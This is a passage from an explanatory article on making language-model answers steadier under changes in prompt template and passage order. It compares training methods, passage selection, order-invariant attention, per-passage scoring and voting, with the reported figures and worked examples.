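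The gain also depends on the scoring. When Sadrieh had the models rank given answer options instead of writing an answer, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 for the small Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 for the small Qwen. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides differences in what a model would write and leaves capable models little room to improve. The small models had plenty of room, though, because they ranked the right option first less than half the time. The training may have steadied how they write answers more than which answer they rate most probable.

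Bad templates also led to much lower scores, even with Prompt-TIES. The small Llama averaged 59 with the best template for each set of questions and 30 with the worst.

Two older methods in the comparison add a penalty to the training loss. One, PPCL, penalizes differences between the probabilities a model gives under different templates. It produced the lowest variance of all methods for Llama 3.1 8B (0.022) but the highest for both Qwen models. Using all the templates in each set (6.3 on average) instead of one helped modestly, raising the small Qwen's score from 52.1 to 54.9 and lowering its variance from 0.133 to 0.119.

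### Choosing fewer passages

Removing distractors before they reach the model prevents them from misleading it. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each passage with leave-one-out, using the log probability of the right answer rather than the answer the model gave. The system keeps every passage with a positive score. Because the right answer isn't known when a real question comes in, the researchers trained a small model to predict the scores from the question and the passages.

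With ten retrieved passages, this selection raised Qwen 2.5 7B's share of exact answers on Natural Questions from 38.5% to 47.4%. Llama 3 8B gained 5.5 points. Selection by the true scores would have raised Qwen to 50.6%. The system also ran faster, because the language model had less text to process. With 50 passages, selecting and answering took 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.81 seconds for answering from all of them.

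Iratni and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether a question requires two, three or four facts, and retrieved that many passages. The table shows the share of exact answers on MuSiQue.

| Selection | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Always five passages | 17.7% |
| Top passages, number set by the classifier | 16.2% |
| Number set by the classifier, passages chosen from five by a language model | 19.9% |
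| Number and passages both chosen by a language model | 17.1% |

The classifier alone made answers worse because the search often ranked a needed passage fourth or fifth. With a different retriever, even using the correct number of passages scored 12.8%, compared with 14.1% for always using five. The classifier beat every fixed number only when the researchers simulated a perfect search.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) selects individual sentences. A network with only 3 million parameters estimates how useful a set of sentences is for a question. The program uses these estimates to compute approximate Shapley values over 50 random sentence orders, then keeps the half of the sentences with the highest values. The table shows exact answers from GPT-5.4.

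| Questions | Full text | Half, chosen by Shapley value | Half, chosen by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.1% | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.9% | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| MuSiQue | 53.3% | 46.6% | 37.2% |

Pruning removed half the text but improved none of these scores. A strong model may already handle the distractors, in which case removing sentences mainly risks losing a fact needed for the answer.

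Like a retriever, a filter has a cut-off, and a typo in the question can push a passage across it. In Deng and colleagues' data, about 80% of passages had scores near zero, where their cut-off lies. Losing such a passage usually does little harm, because a score near zero should mean that it hardly matters. The loss can matter when the filter's prediction is wrong, when two answers are nearly tied, or when two passages contain the same fact, because leave-one-out then gives both passages scores that are too low. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates before computing the scores, but two differently worded passages can still share a fact.

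Chen and colleagues derive how many random orders guarantee the right selection. Let Δ be the gap between the true values of the last sentence kept and the first one dropped. If the network's estimates were exact and lay between 0 and 1, the program would need

M ≥ 8 ln(2n/δ) / Δ²

orders for n sentences, where δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. With 10 sentences and δ = 5%, a gap of 0.1 requires about 4,800 orders and a gap of 0.01 about 480,000. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer may do in practice, but 50 orders guarantee little when the gap is small. Because the orders are random, the program may even keep different sentences when it receives the same question twice.

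All three papers report accuracy rather than flips. They show that selection can improve answers, but not that it makes them steadier.

### Treating the passages as a set

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that changes the attention calculation so that the order of the passages doesn't affect the output. PINE removes causal masking between passages. Words in each passage can then draw on all the other passages, but within their own passage they still draw only on earlier words.

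PINE then assigns new positions. For each passage, it computes how much attention that passage gives to each of the others when positions are ignored, and places the ones that receive more attention closer to it. Neither step uses the original order. If one layer's output doesn't depend on the order, the next layer's doesn't either, so the proof extends through the whole model.

PINE works without training. With PINE, Llama 3 70B scored 1.2 points above its usual average with 10 passages and 2.0 points below it with 20. It also took about eight times as long with 20 passages, although the researchers had not optimized their code.

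A simpler design prevents passages from attending to each other and numbers them from the same starting position. Wang and colleagues found that it performed much worse. In one test, Llama 3 8B had to pick the better of two solutions to a reasoning problem. It chose correctly 65.3% of the time with ordinary attention, 73.4% with PINE and 56.5% with the simpler design, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The simpler design makes the comparison difficult because neither solution can attend to the other.

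Part of that loss may come from using the design on models that weren't trained for it. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) retrained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to read the options of multiple-choice questions as a set. Here too, the options share a starting position and can't attend to each other, but the rest of the prompt can attend to all of them. If the options could attend to each other, the model could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because the same words would occupy the same positions. The retrained models did at least as well as ordinary ones on randomly ordered options. Answer options seldom need to be read together, though, so this result doesn't show that the design would work for facts spread over several passages.

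These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Reordering the options still changes the order in which the model adds numbers, so Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher precision.

A system can also avoid the problem without changing the model, by asking the question once for each passage and combining the results:

score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(y | question, passage i)

Here y is a possible answer and wᵢ is the weight of passage i, such as its search score. The order of the passages doesn't affect the sum. Suppose all weights are equal and the question is when *The Magic Flute* premiered. The gold passage gives "1791" a probability of 0.9, and a passage about *Don Giovanni* gives "1787" a probability of 0.5, so the right answer wins. With two such distractors, "1787" wins by 1.0 to 0.9. A model that processed all three passages together might have detected that two of them concern another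 opera.

The method fails when no single passage is enough to answer the question. If one passage names an opera's composer and another gives the composer's birthplace, neither call has enough information to establish where the composer of that opera was born. A second search for the composer's name could solve this, but a small change in wording could then alter which passages either search returns.

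### Voting

Voting means asking the model several versions of a prompt and taking the most common answer. It requires no access to the model's internals, and the versions can differ in wording or in the order of the passages. When Salinas and Morstatter tried voting across small prompt edits, only ChatGPT's math answers improved.

The table shows why the benefit varies. It assumes two possible answers and five independent votes.

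| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority is right | Two single answers disagree | Two five-vote majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 48% | 43% |

Voting makes answers much steadier when they already seldom change. It helps little when two answers are nearly tied, and when the model favors a wrong answer, voting makes that answer more frequent. Wang and colleagues had two models judge pairs of solutions in both orders, then combined each model's judgments. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 65.3% to 69.0% for Llama 3 8B but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% for Qwen 1.5 7B.

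Voting over every order of the passages removes the effect of order, apart from ties, but k passages have k! orders. Five passages need 120 calls, and ten need 3,628,800. Egressy and Stühmer used such votes as a comparison and stopped at 24 of the 120 orders for questions with five options. Sampling the orders takes fewer calls, but a different sample can produce a different winner. Sadrieh points out that every question needs the extra calls, and that the sensitivity returns when the voting stops.

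Agreement among the votes also gives a rough measure of confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 80 of 100 questions and a 40% chance on the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but when five independent votes all agree, the answer is right 97% of the time. Now suppose that for 10 of the hard questions, the prompt contains a passage that misleads the model however the question is worded. Overall accuracy falls to 76%, and unanimous answers are right only 81% of the time. Rewording the question won't expose these errors, because all five votes rely on the same misleading passage, but leaving out a different passage for each vote might.

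### Which changes are wanted

Sadrieh compared answers to the six questions on which the small Llama had varied most after ordinary training. One asked whether getting engaged was more likely to lead a couple to plan a wedding or to take some time apart. The ordinarily trained model chose the wedding under three of seven templates. The version trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all seven templates on four of the six questions, but one of those four answers was wrong. Because Sadrieh had picked questions on which the first model was unstable, almost any other model would have looked steadier on them.

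Retrieving passages would have no purpose if they never changed a model's answers. In an example from Deng and colleagues about Donald Trump's second presidency, a retrieved passage names JD Vance as vice president. A model trained before the 2024 election should change its answer when given that passage.

Even the order of a prompt's contents can carry information. If a prompt lists news reports by date without giving the dates, the order shows which report is the latest, and a model that treats them as a set loses that information. Training for invariance has the same problem, because someone has to decide which prompts mean the same thing. Sadrieh discarded templates that turned one task into another, such as one that asked for the topic of a text instead of its ending. Training a model to respond the same way to both requests would teach it to ignore the instruction.

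A test of steadiness therefore needs both edits that should not change the answer, such as an extra space or a new passage order, and edits that should, such as replacing the year in the only passage that gives one. Suppose one system changes 2% of its answers after the first kind of edit and 60% after the second, while another changes 5% and 95%. The first system is steadier, but it would keep giving the old answer after four in ten real corrections to its documents.
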